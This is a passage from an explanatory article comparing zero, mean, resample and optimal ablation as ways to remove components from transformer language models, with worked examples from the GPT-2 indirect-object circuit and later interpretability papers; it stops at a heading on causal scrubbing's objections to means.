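# Mean ablation and resample ablation: two ways to remove a component from a language model

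## What it means to remove part of a language model

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They disable the part, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. In a language model, disabling a part means overwriting its activation, the list of numbers it produces on a given input. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the part's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's activation on one other prompt. Zero ablation, the simplest method, replaces it with zeros. The three methods can give quite different results for the same part because of how a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) passes information from layer to layer.

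### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then keeps one running vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

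Each layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with high weight. The MLP works on one position at a time and passes the vector there through a set of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

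GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which most of the examples below run, has twelve layers of twelve heads each and a stream 768 numbers wide. Since every part only ever adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

final stream = token and position embeddings + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs

Suppose a researcher wants to remove one head. If they delete its term from the sum, later layers still receive 768 numbers, the same ones they would receive if the head had output a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this naive deletion is zero ablation. The architecture has no separate signal for a missing part, so anyone who removes one has to choose what later layers receive in place of its output.

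### The replacements in one notation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, borrow a notation from causal inference that makes the choice explicit. Let x be the clean prompt, meaning the prompt under test, and let a(x) be the activation of some component on it. A component can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a sparse feature, which is a direction in activation space that a second, separately trained network picks out. Then

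M(x; do(a = ã))

is the model's output when the researcher runs it on x, overwrites a(x) with ã, and lets everything downstream recompute as usual. The methods differ only in ã.

| Method | Value written in (ã) |
| --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of a(x′) over all prompts x′ in a reference set |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) for one donor prompt x′ |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss |

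The reference set is the pool of prompts that supplies the replacement. The researcher either averages over the pool or takes a single donor from it. A donor can be drawn at random, or it can be matched, meaning that the researcher builds it from the clean prompt by changing only the words that matter for the task. Resample ablation with a matched donor is also called activation patching or counterfactual ablation.

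*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the method in the last row of the table, distinguishes total ablation from partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement value is independent of the clean prompt, as it is with zero, a mean, an optimal constant or an activation from a random donor. In partial ablation, the replacement comes from a matched donor, which shares most of its tokens with the clean prompt, so its activation can still carry information about that prompt.

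### Why zero is not neutral

Nothing in training makes zero a neutral replacement for a component's output. If a head's output stays near some average on every input, later layers' weights have adapted to a residual stream that contains that average. Wang and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model may rely on this average as an implicit bias term, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

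Splitting the activation in two makes the point precise. Write

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the component's average over the reference set and δ(x) is how far this prompt departs from it. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, spells out. An extreme case comes from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, by way of *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024): a head that adds 100 to the stream whatever the input. Such a head transmits no information about the prompt. Zero ablation could still wreck the model's performance and make the head look vital, whereas mean ablation would change nothing.

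Zero can also do something worse than remove too much: it can push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons in models that judge statements true or false. For each pair of statements, one true and one false, they place any written-in value v on a scale

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the clean statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the clean one. The clean activation sits at λ = 1, the partner's at λ = −1, and a value with no true-or-false signal at λ = 0. Zero ablation sets v = 0 and so lands at 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero. Take a neuron with activation 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one. Then m = 8, Δ = −4, and zero lands at λ = −4, four times as far from neutral as the activation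 on the false statement. The ablation was meant to delete a signal and has instead written in a strong one of the opposite sign.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method across seven model families. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were close to zero and the two methods agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. This disagreement matters because the field's favourite test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small.

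Li and Janson measured how much the model's loss rose when they ablated single heads and MLP layers on the name-completion task described below. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as replacing it with zero. Neither constant contains any information about the prompt, so most of the damage under zero ablation came from the zeros themselves rather than from the missing information.

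Some researchers still use zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to test complete removal because mean replacement barely distinguished between groups of heads in early experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges that zero is arbitrary but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with means as a check. *Causal scrubbing* describes a method for testing interpretability claims. Its developers prefer resampling but consider zero ablation slightly more reasonable in a model trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

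### Circuits, nodes and edges

Researchers usually study more than one component because they want to find the circuit, which is the subset of components, or of connections between components, that carries out some task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges run from each component to every later one that takes its output as input.

Node ablation overwrites a component's output for every later component that uses it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) replaced outputs with zeros and noted that the change affects everything downstream, including where later heads attend. The paper also used a more limited version that froze all attention patterns at their original values, so that only the content the heads moved could change.

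Edge ablation is more selective. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can alter it for a single reader. If a later component normally reads the vector s, the researcher feeds it

s − a(x) + ã

and leaves s untouched for everyone else. Only the chosen connection carries the replacement.

Whichever unit they use, researchers can test whether the task needs a circuit by ablating it and seeing whether the model fails. They can also test whether the circuit is enough by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the model still succeeds. The two tests can give different results. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) traced single predictions in a model he trained on the GPT-2 small architecture, using neurons and slices of attention heads as components. Thirteen components were necessary for a prediction, but eight were enough to produce it when every other component at that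 position was set to zero. Eight components chosen at random failed to produce any of 115 predictions.

The second test overwrites most of the model, so a poor replacement value does far more harm there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) zeroed 71 to 95% of edges, and accuracy fell below 0.4% in models with 410 million parameters or more. With means instead of zeros, the circuits kept 14 to 68% accuracy on the kind of input used to find them.

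### The indirect-object task

The standard test bed for these methods is indirect-object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling them with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects, and varied which name comes first. For comparison, they built ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no answer is correct. The replacement activations come from these ABC prompts.

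To score the model, researchers take the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the prompt. If the logits are 16.0 for "Mary" and 12.5 for "John", the difference is 3.5, and the model considers "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.5). Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. Anything that raises or lowers both logits by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged.

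Faithfulness asks how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. With F for the model in which everything outside the circuit is ablated, and M for the intact model,

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of F) / (logit difference of M)

If the ablated model gives "Mary" a logit of 14.9 and "John" 12.1, its logit difference is 2.8 and the circuit's faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. The score exceeds 100% when the circuit's logit difference is larger than the whole model's, and it is negative when the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit.

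Their circuit has 26 attention heads of seven types. The usual label gives layer and head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. In the example prompt they do the following:

- Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the next position, "went".
- Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend from the second "John" to the first and write down where the earlier copy stands.
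- Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, less cleanly, 5.8 and 5.9) reach the same result by another route, attending from the second "John" to "went", where the previous-token heads left their information.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S is for subject) carry that signal to the final position, "to", and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from "to" to the name that remains, "Mary", and raise its logit.
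- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Backup name movers, eight heads in layers 9 to 11, take over much of the name movers' work when a researcher ablates those, an instance of what later papers call self-repair.

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact throughout, so the circuit explains the attention heads' share of the task and little else.

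### One head, two replacements

For example, the output of name mover 9.9 at the position of "to" in the Mary and John prompt carries the information that a name comes next, which is the same on every prompt of this kind. It also carries the particular name, "Mary".

A researcher first replaces that output with its mean over many ABC prompts. The mean keeps what the prompts have in common, so later layers still receive the information that a name should come next. The effects of particular names largely cancel out. At most, the mean slightly raises the scores of all the names on the list, by about the same amount for "Mary" and "John", so the head no longer helps to decide between them.

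Next, the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a single donor prompt, the one about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Like the mean, this output carries the information that a name is due and gives "Mary" no advantage over "John". But the head produced this vector on a real sentence, so it also carries that sentence's content. In the earlier notation, the mean leaves μ, while the donor leaves μ + δ(x′), where δ(x′) is some mixture of Gary, Nora and Naomi. The logits for those names can rise, and every head after 9.9 now reads a stream with traces of names that do not appear in the original prompt.

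## Choosing the prompts that supply the replacement

Both replacements for head 9.9 kept the information that a name comes next, because every ABC prompt ends where a name is expected. If the researcher had taken the activations from newspaper articles, both operations would have removed most of that information as well as the name "Mary".

Miller and colleagues state that mean and resample ablation both delete information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve information that is constant across it. The instruction "mean-ablate head 9.9" is therefore incomplete without a reference set. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes this in its definitions by evaluating a circuit together with a patching setting, which specifies which activations to replace and where their new values come from.

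### Constant information survives

Let s(x) be the strength of one signal in a component's activation on prompt x, for instance how far the activation points in a particular direction. If s has the same value c on every prompt in the reference set, then the mean and every donor also have strength c. Both ablations therefore set the signal to c, which changes it only on clean prompts where s is not already c. If s varies across the reference set, mean ablation sets the signal to its average strength, while resample ablation sets it to the donor's strength.

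Suppose a head outputs a signal of strength 1 when a name has occurred before and 0 otherwise. The signal is then 1 on every IOI prompt, including the clean prompt, and 0 on every ABC prompt. Suppose also that it is 1 on one web text in ten.

| Reference set | Mean writes in | Random donor writes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOI prompts | 1 | always 1 |
| ABC prompts | 0 | always 0 |
| Web text | 0.1 | 1 in a tenth of draws, otherwise 0 |

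With IOI prompts as the reference set, neither ablation changes the signal, so a head that only detected repetition would look useless. With ABC prompts, both ablations remove the signal completely. The two methods differ only with web text. The mean leaves a tenth of the signal on every run, while a random donor removes it entirely in nine runs out of ten and leaves it at full strength in the other. The donor's signal also averages 0.1 over many draws, but no single web text produces that value, and later layers may respond differently to a constant 0.1 than to a mixture of zeros and ones.

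Some information that stays constant across prompts, such as token position, has little to do with the words in them. In a toy model that Miller and colleagues studied, the only useful content one connection carries is the position of each token. Resampling leaves that content intact because it is the same for every input.

### Why Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts

Wang and colleagues did not average over the IOI prompts themselves. That would have removed the particular names, but they judged that it would leave too much information that helps with the task.

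At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads output a signal that the name has occurred before. The name at that position varies across IOI prompts but is always a repeat, so averaging the heads' outputs over these prompts blurs which name it was and preserves the repetition signal. If a researcher used this average to ablate the duplicate-token heads, the S-inhibition heads downstream would still receive that signal, and the ablation would understate the duplicate-token heads' effect.

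No name is repeated in an ABC prompt, so the average output of the duplicate-token heads on these prompts doesn't signal a repetition. When a researcher writes that average into a run on an IOI prompt, where a name is repeated, it removes the signal these heads would normally provide.

The ABC prompts keep the grammar of the IOI sentences, so the word after the final "to" should still be a name. Wang and colleagues wanted to preserve this because they were not trying to explain grammar. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if researchers take that behavior as given and want only the mechanism that picks the right name. Their advice assumes that the means are taken over prompts like the ABC set. Means over web text would remove much of the information that a name comes next, so a circuit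 tested that way would also have to supply that information.

### Templates and token positions

A transformer produces a separate activation at every token position, so "the mean over ABC prompts" doesn't specify which positions go into the average. *Thinking Sparks!* makes the choice explicit by labeling its mean with the head, the token position and the reference set.

Averaging position by position works only if each position plays the same role in every prompt, which is not true across Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. Counting punctuation marks as tokens, the tenth token of "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to" is the repeated name. In the template that begins "Then, [B] and [A] had a lot of fun at the [PLACE]", it is "fun". In "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", it is the comma. An average over all three would mix activations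 for a name, a noun and a punctuation mark, and would not fit any of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues compute a separate mean for each template at each position. Within a template, the grammatical role of a position is constant, so the ablation preserves information about that role. The prompts must also line up token by token, so Wang and colleagues chose names, places and objects that are each one token long. A two-token name would shift every later word one position to the right.

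For its mean ablation check, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages at each position over all the reference prompts long enough to reach it. For positions beyond the end of the longest reference prompt, it uses a mean over all positions. Because it does not group prompts by template, the method is easy to apply to six quite different tasks, but where sentences differ in structure, the average at one position can combine several grammatical roles.

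### Matched and random donors

Grouping has an exact counterpart in resample ablation. Let g(x) stand for whatever the researcher holds fixed, such as the template, and let x′ range over the reference set. Then

mean within a group: ã = E[a(x′) | g(x′) = g(x)]

donor from the same group: ã drawn from P(a(x′) | g(x′) = g(x))

With the template held fixed, mean ablation replaces the activation with the average E[a | template], and resample ablation replaces it with one draw from P(a | template). Both preserve anything determined by g, the features of the prompt that are held fixed, because it is constant within the group. Using a random donor prompt holds nothing fixed, while using a matched donor holds almost everything fixed except the words that matter for the task. The more g covers, the less either ablation removes. If g covered the entire prompt, the replacement would equal the original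 activation.

Wang and colleagues used both versions. They tested the finished circuit with template means. They found its heads with path patching, which overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. The replacement output came from a matched donor, which is the clean prompt with its names replaced by three random ones. A matched donor keeps more of the prompt fixed than a template mean does. The donor for the running example still contains "store" and "drink", whereas the template mean averages over lists of 20 places and 20 objects. If a head carried "store" to the end of the sentence, the template mean would average it with other places, while the matched donor would preserve it.

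An experiment on the four S-inhibition heads shows how much the result depends on what the donor shares with the clean prompt. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads mark the name to avoid by its identity ("John") and by its position (the second of the two names). Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads at once, using donors that kept, scrambled or reversed each kind of information. The donors below illustrate each case for this prompt.

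| Donor | Identity | Place | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John gave (unchanged) | kept | kept | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul gave | scrambled | kept | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | reversed | kept | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | kept | reversed | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul gave | scrambled | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

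The donor with Anna and Paul is an ordinary IOI prompt with the names in the same order. It preserves 69% of the logit difference because the earlier copy of the repeated name is in the same position in both sentences. A donor with the other order makes the logit difference negative. If a researcher drew IOI donors at random, with the two orders equally common, these two very different outcomes would average about 0.25, and the four heads would look nearly indispensable. If the researcher instead treated each name order as its own template, every donor would match the original prompt's order, the logit difference would be 2.45, and the same heads would look only moderately useful.

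The last row changes only one word, from "John" to "Mary", and the model's output now favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it favored the right one. Such a donor carries the opposite signal, which is −1 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for their neurons, where 0 is neutral. An ABC donor has no repeated name, so it comes closer to deleting the signal.

### Matched counterfactuals in recent papers

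*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* pairs every clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different correct answer, and its mean ablation averages over the corrupted prompts of whichever task it is testing. What the pairs share differs by task:

- For addition, the partner is another problem drawn at random from the same batch, so only the format is the same.
- For Boolean logic, the partner has one small change that flips the truth value of the expression.
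- For multiple-choice questions, the partner has the same question and answers in a different order, so only the letter of the correct answer changes.
- For IOI, the two names exchange roles, so that the other name becomes correct.

The corrupted IOI prompts still contain a repeated name, so averages over them can retain information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts to remove that information. Both papers nevertheless call the method mean ablation and apply it to the same task.

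Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use matched prompts to find a circuit and means to test it. They study subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and its partner "The parent" to "is". They score neurons on 300 such pairs, using the difference between each neuron's two activations. They then test the resulting circuit on 40 further pairs by setting everything outside it to its mean over the task's dataset. Every prompt calls for a verb, so the mean keeps that information, but it averages out whether the subject is singular or plural, provided the averaged prompts contain both.

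To build matched pairs, researchers must know in advance which words matter. Arora and colleagues note that for many interesting behaviours, nobody has a hypothesis from which to build such pairs. They therefore repeated the scoring without paired prompts, using zero as the baseline for each neuron, but still used the mean as the replacement when testing the circuits. Activations inside the MLP still gave much smaller circuits than the MLP's outputs did.

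Matched pairs can also hide part of a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, with most weights set to zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. In one task, the model sees a variable and must continue with ".add" if the variable holds a set or "+=" if it holds a string. To do this, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string, and a later head uses that name to find the place and read the type.

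The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the type. A matched donor therefore supplies the same name, so replacing the copying head's output has no effect. Names vary between pairs, so a random donor would usually supply the wrong name. Gao and colleagues conclude that activation patching with these pairs would completely ignore the name-copying part of the circuit. In their early experiments, patching also made good scores much easier to reach, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

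### General text as the reference set

Gao and colleagues instead replace each deleted node, at every token position, with its mean activation over the model's training text. Their nodes are very small, such as single neurons or channels of an attention head. The training text contains many kinds of code, so the mean retains almost nothing specific to the task. The circuit itself therefore has to handle the variable's name and any other context that the task's prompts share.

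Gao and colleagues also have a version of the task in which the variable always has the same name. A mean over that version's prompts would preserve the name, just as an IOI mean preserves repetition. A mean over the training text removes the name in both versions. But all of their training data is Python, so their means still contain whatever the model represents equally in all Python code, which would not be true of means over ordinary web text.

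A broad reference set matches the tested prompt less closely. General text has no shared template, so a given position has no consistent role for the mean to preserve. *Thinking Sparks!* describes mean ablation as often preferable in controlled settings such as IOI, where the mean over a well-matched reference set preserves the structure that all the prompts share.

Using random donors from general text is a stricter test still. *Causal scrubbing* requires that a supposedly irrelevant component can take any value it had during training without harming the result. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They used mean ablation instead, and also checked that deleting the circuit destroys performance on the task.

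### What a report has to state

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier papers on six points, including the kind of component, the replacement value and the token positions, and found that no two papers agreed on all six. They recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely. For the replacement value, the word "mean" or "resample" alone is not precise enough.

A reader needs to know which prompts supplied the replacement and how the researcher grouped them. "ABC prompts, averaged within each template" specifies the experiment, but "the IOI dataset" could mean the prompts with a repeated name or the ones without. The reader also needs to know whether the researcher used a separate value for each token position or one value for all of them.

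The number of prompts matters because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of each. With n independent reference prompts, the replacement is

ã = μ + (1/n) · (δ(x′₁) + … + δ(x′ₙ))

where μ is the true mean and each δ is one prompt's departure from it. The expected squared size of the leftover part is 1/n of what a single donor leaves. With n = 1 the formula is resample ablation with a random donor, so the two methods are the ends of one range. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven examples per template, which leaves a residue about 38% as large as a single donor's. Miller and colleagues used a set of 100 ABC prompts in their own comparison and found that the circuit's score changes with the size of the set. For resample ablation, the corresponding number is how many pairs of clean prompt and donor go into the result. Wang and colleagues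 used more than 200 for path patching. If an experiment removes several components at once, readers also need to know whether one donor supplied them all, because activations from the same prompt are correlated.

Finally, a report has to state what the donor and the clean prompt have in common. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a labelling task from examples in the prompt. Its first version used the next prompt as the donor and took the mean over every pair of labels in the test set. Matching both the donor and the mean to the clean prompt's labels reversed one result. On prompts with arbitrary symbols as labels, the score for a Qwen model's circuit fell from +0.49 to −0.28, while the scores for a Llama model and SmolLM3 rose. Even a matched donor has the same correct answer as the clean prompt about half the time, and in those draws the evidence for the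 right label can survive the ablation.

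## How an average and a sampled activation act on later layers

Given the same reference set, mean and resample ablation draw on the same activations but average at different points. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the later layers once. Resample ablation runs the later layers on one sampled activation at a time, and the researcher then averages the outputs. The order matters when the later layers respond nonlinearly to the activation, and much of the disagreement over which method is better comes from such cases.

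### Averaging before and after the later layers

Let f(x, y) be the output when the kept part of the model sees the clean prompt x and the researcher sets the ablated part to y. The output can be a logit difference, a loss or any other number. Suppose a random donor supplies y, with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each entry of y varies and how the entries vary together. Then

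mean ablation: f(x, E[y]) = f(x, μ)

resample ablation, averaged over donors: E[f(x, y)]

A single resampled run gives f(x, y) for one donor, which is a noisy estimate of E[f(x, y)].

The two methods agree on average over donors if f is linear in y, meaning that an extra unit of y always changes the output by the same amount. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) gives an example in which a weighted sum of the components' activations determines the model's answer. If a component has activation α(x) and weight β, replacing that activation with the one from a donor x′ changes the sum by β(α(x′) − α(x)). The average change over donors is β(ᾱ − α(x)), where ᾱ is the component's average activation. Mean ablation produces the same change in one run.

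If f curves, the two methods separate. Near μ,

f(x, y) ≈ f(x, μ) + g·(y − μ) + ½ (y − μ)ᵀH(y − μ)

where g is the slope of f and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to y. The slope term vanishes on averaging because y − μ averages to zero. That leaves

E[f(x, y)] − f(x, μ) ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The gap is large when the donors vary a lot in directions where the output bends sharply. If a researcher draws donors only from the clean prompt's own template, Σ describes that smaller group and is on average smaller, which usually narrows the gap.

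The formula is exact when f is quadratic and a good approximation when the donors stay close to their mean. It can be very inaccurate when f has a threshold, as parts of real models do. In one circuit that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse Python models, a channel's strength tracks how deeply the current position is nested in lists. A later attention head writes a signal only when that strength passes a cutoff, which happens inside nested lists.

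Suppose the channel is 0 outside lists, 1 in a flat list and 2 in a nested one, and that these cases make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training text. The mean is 0.25, which is below the cutoff, so the head never writes its signal under mean ablation. Under resampling, it writes the signal in 5% of runs. The formula predicts no gap between the two methods because the head's response is flat around 0.25, but the gap comes entirely from donors whose values are above the cutoff.

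### Squared error: noise has a cost

Suppose a model predicts a number by adding y, the removed component's output, to what the kept part contributes, and the researcher scores the prediction by squared error. Let μ be the mean of y, and let r be the target minus the prediction when y is set to μ. Mean ablation gives an error of r². With a donor's value of y, the error is (r − δ)², where δ = y − μ. Averaged over donors, this is r² + Var(y), which is exactly Var(y) more than under mean ablation.

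For example, suppose the target is 10, the kept part contributes 7, and donors supply 1 or 3 equally often. Mean ablation substitutes the average, 2, so the prediction is 9 and the squared error is 1. Resample ablation gives predictions of 8 and 10, with squared errors of 4 and 0. These average to 2, which exceeds the mean-ablation error by 1, the variance of the donor values.

This alone does not show that resampling exaggerates the damage, because the component also varied in the intact model. The table gives the average squared error in two extreme cases for a component that outputs +2 or −2 equally often.

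| Role of the component in the intact model | Intact | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies exactly what the rest of the prediction lacks | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Adds noise unrelated to the answer | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Resampling the useful component does twice as much damage as replacing it with its mean. Half the donors supply the right value, but the other half miss by 4, for a squared error of 16. Resampling the noisy component changes nothing, while mean ablation improves the model by removing the noise.

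Over all the clean prompts, the error rises by 2·Cov(r, δ) under resampling and by 2·Cov(r, δ) − Var(y) under mean ablation, where r is what the prediction lacks, δ is what the component supplied, and Cov is their covariance. The increase under resampling is therefore zero exactly when the component's variation is uncorrelated with r. Under mean ablation, the increase can also be zero for a component whose variation is half useful and half noise.

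*Causal scrubbing* relies on this property to handle superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. In a toy model with two independent variables and one neuron, the paper leaves the interference unexplained and resamples it from other examples. This moves the errors to different examples but keeps the average loss about the same. Both variables average zero, so replacing the interference with its mean would delete it and make the explained model look more accurate than the real one.

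### A logit gap of 3

Whether donor noise in the logits matters depends on the measure. If mean ablation leaves a logit difference of 3 between "Mary" and "John", and donors add or subtract 4 equally often, resampling gives a difference of 7 or −1. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for a model that favors the wrong name by 3. Probabilities and losses consider only the two names.

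| Measure | Mean (3) | Donors (7 or −1) | Mean (−3) | Donors (1 or −7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average logit difference | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Average probability of "Mary" | 95% | 63% | 5% | 37% |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.66 | 3.05 | 3.66 |

The average logit difference is the same under both methods. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% when the model was right and raises it from 0% to 50% when it was wrong, because half the donors flip the sign of the logit difference. If the donors added or subtracted only 2, the sign would never change and accuracy would be the same under both methods.

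Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. It is a convex function of the logits, so noise in the logits can only raise its average. In both cases here the rise is 0.61. The second-order formula gives only 0.36 because it is inaccurate for a spread as wide as ±4. If the later layers are linear, resampling can never give a lower average loss than mean ablation, but curvature inside the network can reverse that order.

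The size of the noise relative to the signal depends on the pool. Ahmad and colleagues use a true-or-false scale on which the clean activation is 1, neutral is 0, and its partner's activation is −1. If the pair's two activations differ by Δ, a pool with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of 2σ/|Δ| on this scale.

The neuron in the earlier example has activation 10 on the true statement and 6 on the false one. If the pool averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2, mean ablation sets the neuron to exactly the neutral value, 8. Resample ablation typically sets it near 10 or 6, which either restores the signal or reverses it.

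Averaging over more donors does not help if the pool's own average is off. If a neuron averages close to zero on general text, resampling from that text amounts on average to zero ablation with added noise, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. If the neuron above averaged zero on that text, both the mean and the average donor would give −4, as zero ablation does.

### Averages are shorter than the vectors they replace

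So far y has been a single number. When it is a vector, averaging also changes its length. Suppose two donors have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each has length 3, but their mean, (1.5, 1.5), has length 2.1. In general

E[‖y‖²] = ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)

so the mean is always shorter than the donors' typical length unless they are all identical. In the example, 9 = 4.5 + 4.5. With hundreds of dimensions and donors pointing in unrelated directions, the mean can be close to zero while every donor is long.

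The length matters because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. In root-mean-square normalization, for which *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* gives the formula, a stream vector r with d entries becomes

N(r) = γ ⊙ r / √(‖r‖²/d + ε)

where γ is a learned weight for each entry, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a small constant. GPT-2's layer normalization also subtracts the vector's own average first. Both divide by the size of the whole stream, so shortening one term amplifies all the others.

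Suppose a kept component writes 2 into a third direction. With a donor, the stream is (3, 0, 2), whose length is 3.6. With the mean, it is (1.5, 1.5, 2), whose length is 2.9. After normalization, ignoring γ and ε, the kept component's entry is 0.96 in the donor's run and 1.19 in the mean's run. The next layer therefore receives a 24% larger signal from the kept component under mean ablation than under resample ablation, even though the component writes 2 in both runs.

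The effect should usually be small for a single head out of 144, but it grows when a researcher removes most of the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication of the sparse-model work, found that the stream just before the final normalization was smaller in the pruned models than in the intact ones. The normalization therefore scaled up whatever was left, so a few nodes that each slightly raised the right answer's score could together give it a high probability.

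To test this explanation, the replication froze the normalization by saving the numbers that the intact model divides by and reusing them in the pruned model. The pruned model then needed a much larger circuit to reach the same loss. These experiments used zero ablation, which usually shortens the stream more than mean ablation does, so the effect they show is close to its largest. On prompts unlike those used for pruning, freezing improved the circuits from one model and worsened those from a smaller one, so it did not settle which circuits were better.

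### Means over few prompts

The traces of single prompts that remain in a mean over n of them have covariance Σ/n, so on average the gap shrinks in proportion:

E[f(x, ȳₙ)] − f(x, μ) ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)/n

where ȳₙ is the average of n activations. In the squared-error example with a donor variance of 4, the extra cost is 4 with one prompt, 0.57 with seven and 0.04 with a hundred.

At n = 1, every clean prompt gets the same donor instead of a fresh one. In the logit example, fresh donors raise the difference on about half the prompts and lower it on the rest, so the average over many clean prompts is near 3. A fixed donor would give 7 on every prompt or −1 on every prompt. Testing more clean prompts would not reveal the problem, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with another reference sample. A mean over seven prompts has the same problem to a lesser degree.

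Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rises steadily as the mean includes more ABC prompts. If the later layers responded linearly, the expected logit difference would not depend on the number of prompts. The rise therefore suggests that the later layers respond nonlinearly, although faithfulness could also drift upwards by chance in a single sequence of growing samples.

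A result from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) helps separate the effect of the donors' spread from the effect of their content. The paper ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone on IOI prompts, then measured how well the ranking picked out the circuit's backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.753 with means and 0.691 with resampled activations. It scored 0.699 with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation in each dimension.

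That noise came from no real sentence, yet it did about as well as the donor activations, so the drop from 0.753 seems to come from the added spread rather than from the content of the donors' sentences. The evidence covers one task in one model, and the paper drew its donor activations from any token position, so they lacked the structure that a position-matched donor would have.

### Three objections to means

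*Causal scrubbing* gives three reasons against using mean or zero ablation to test whether a component matters for an explanation of the model's performance.

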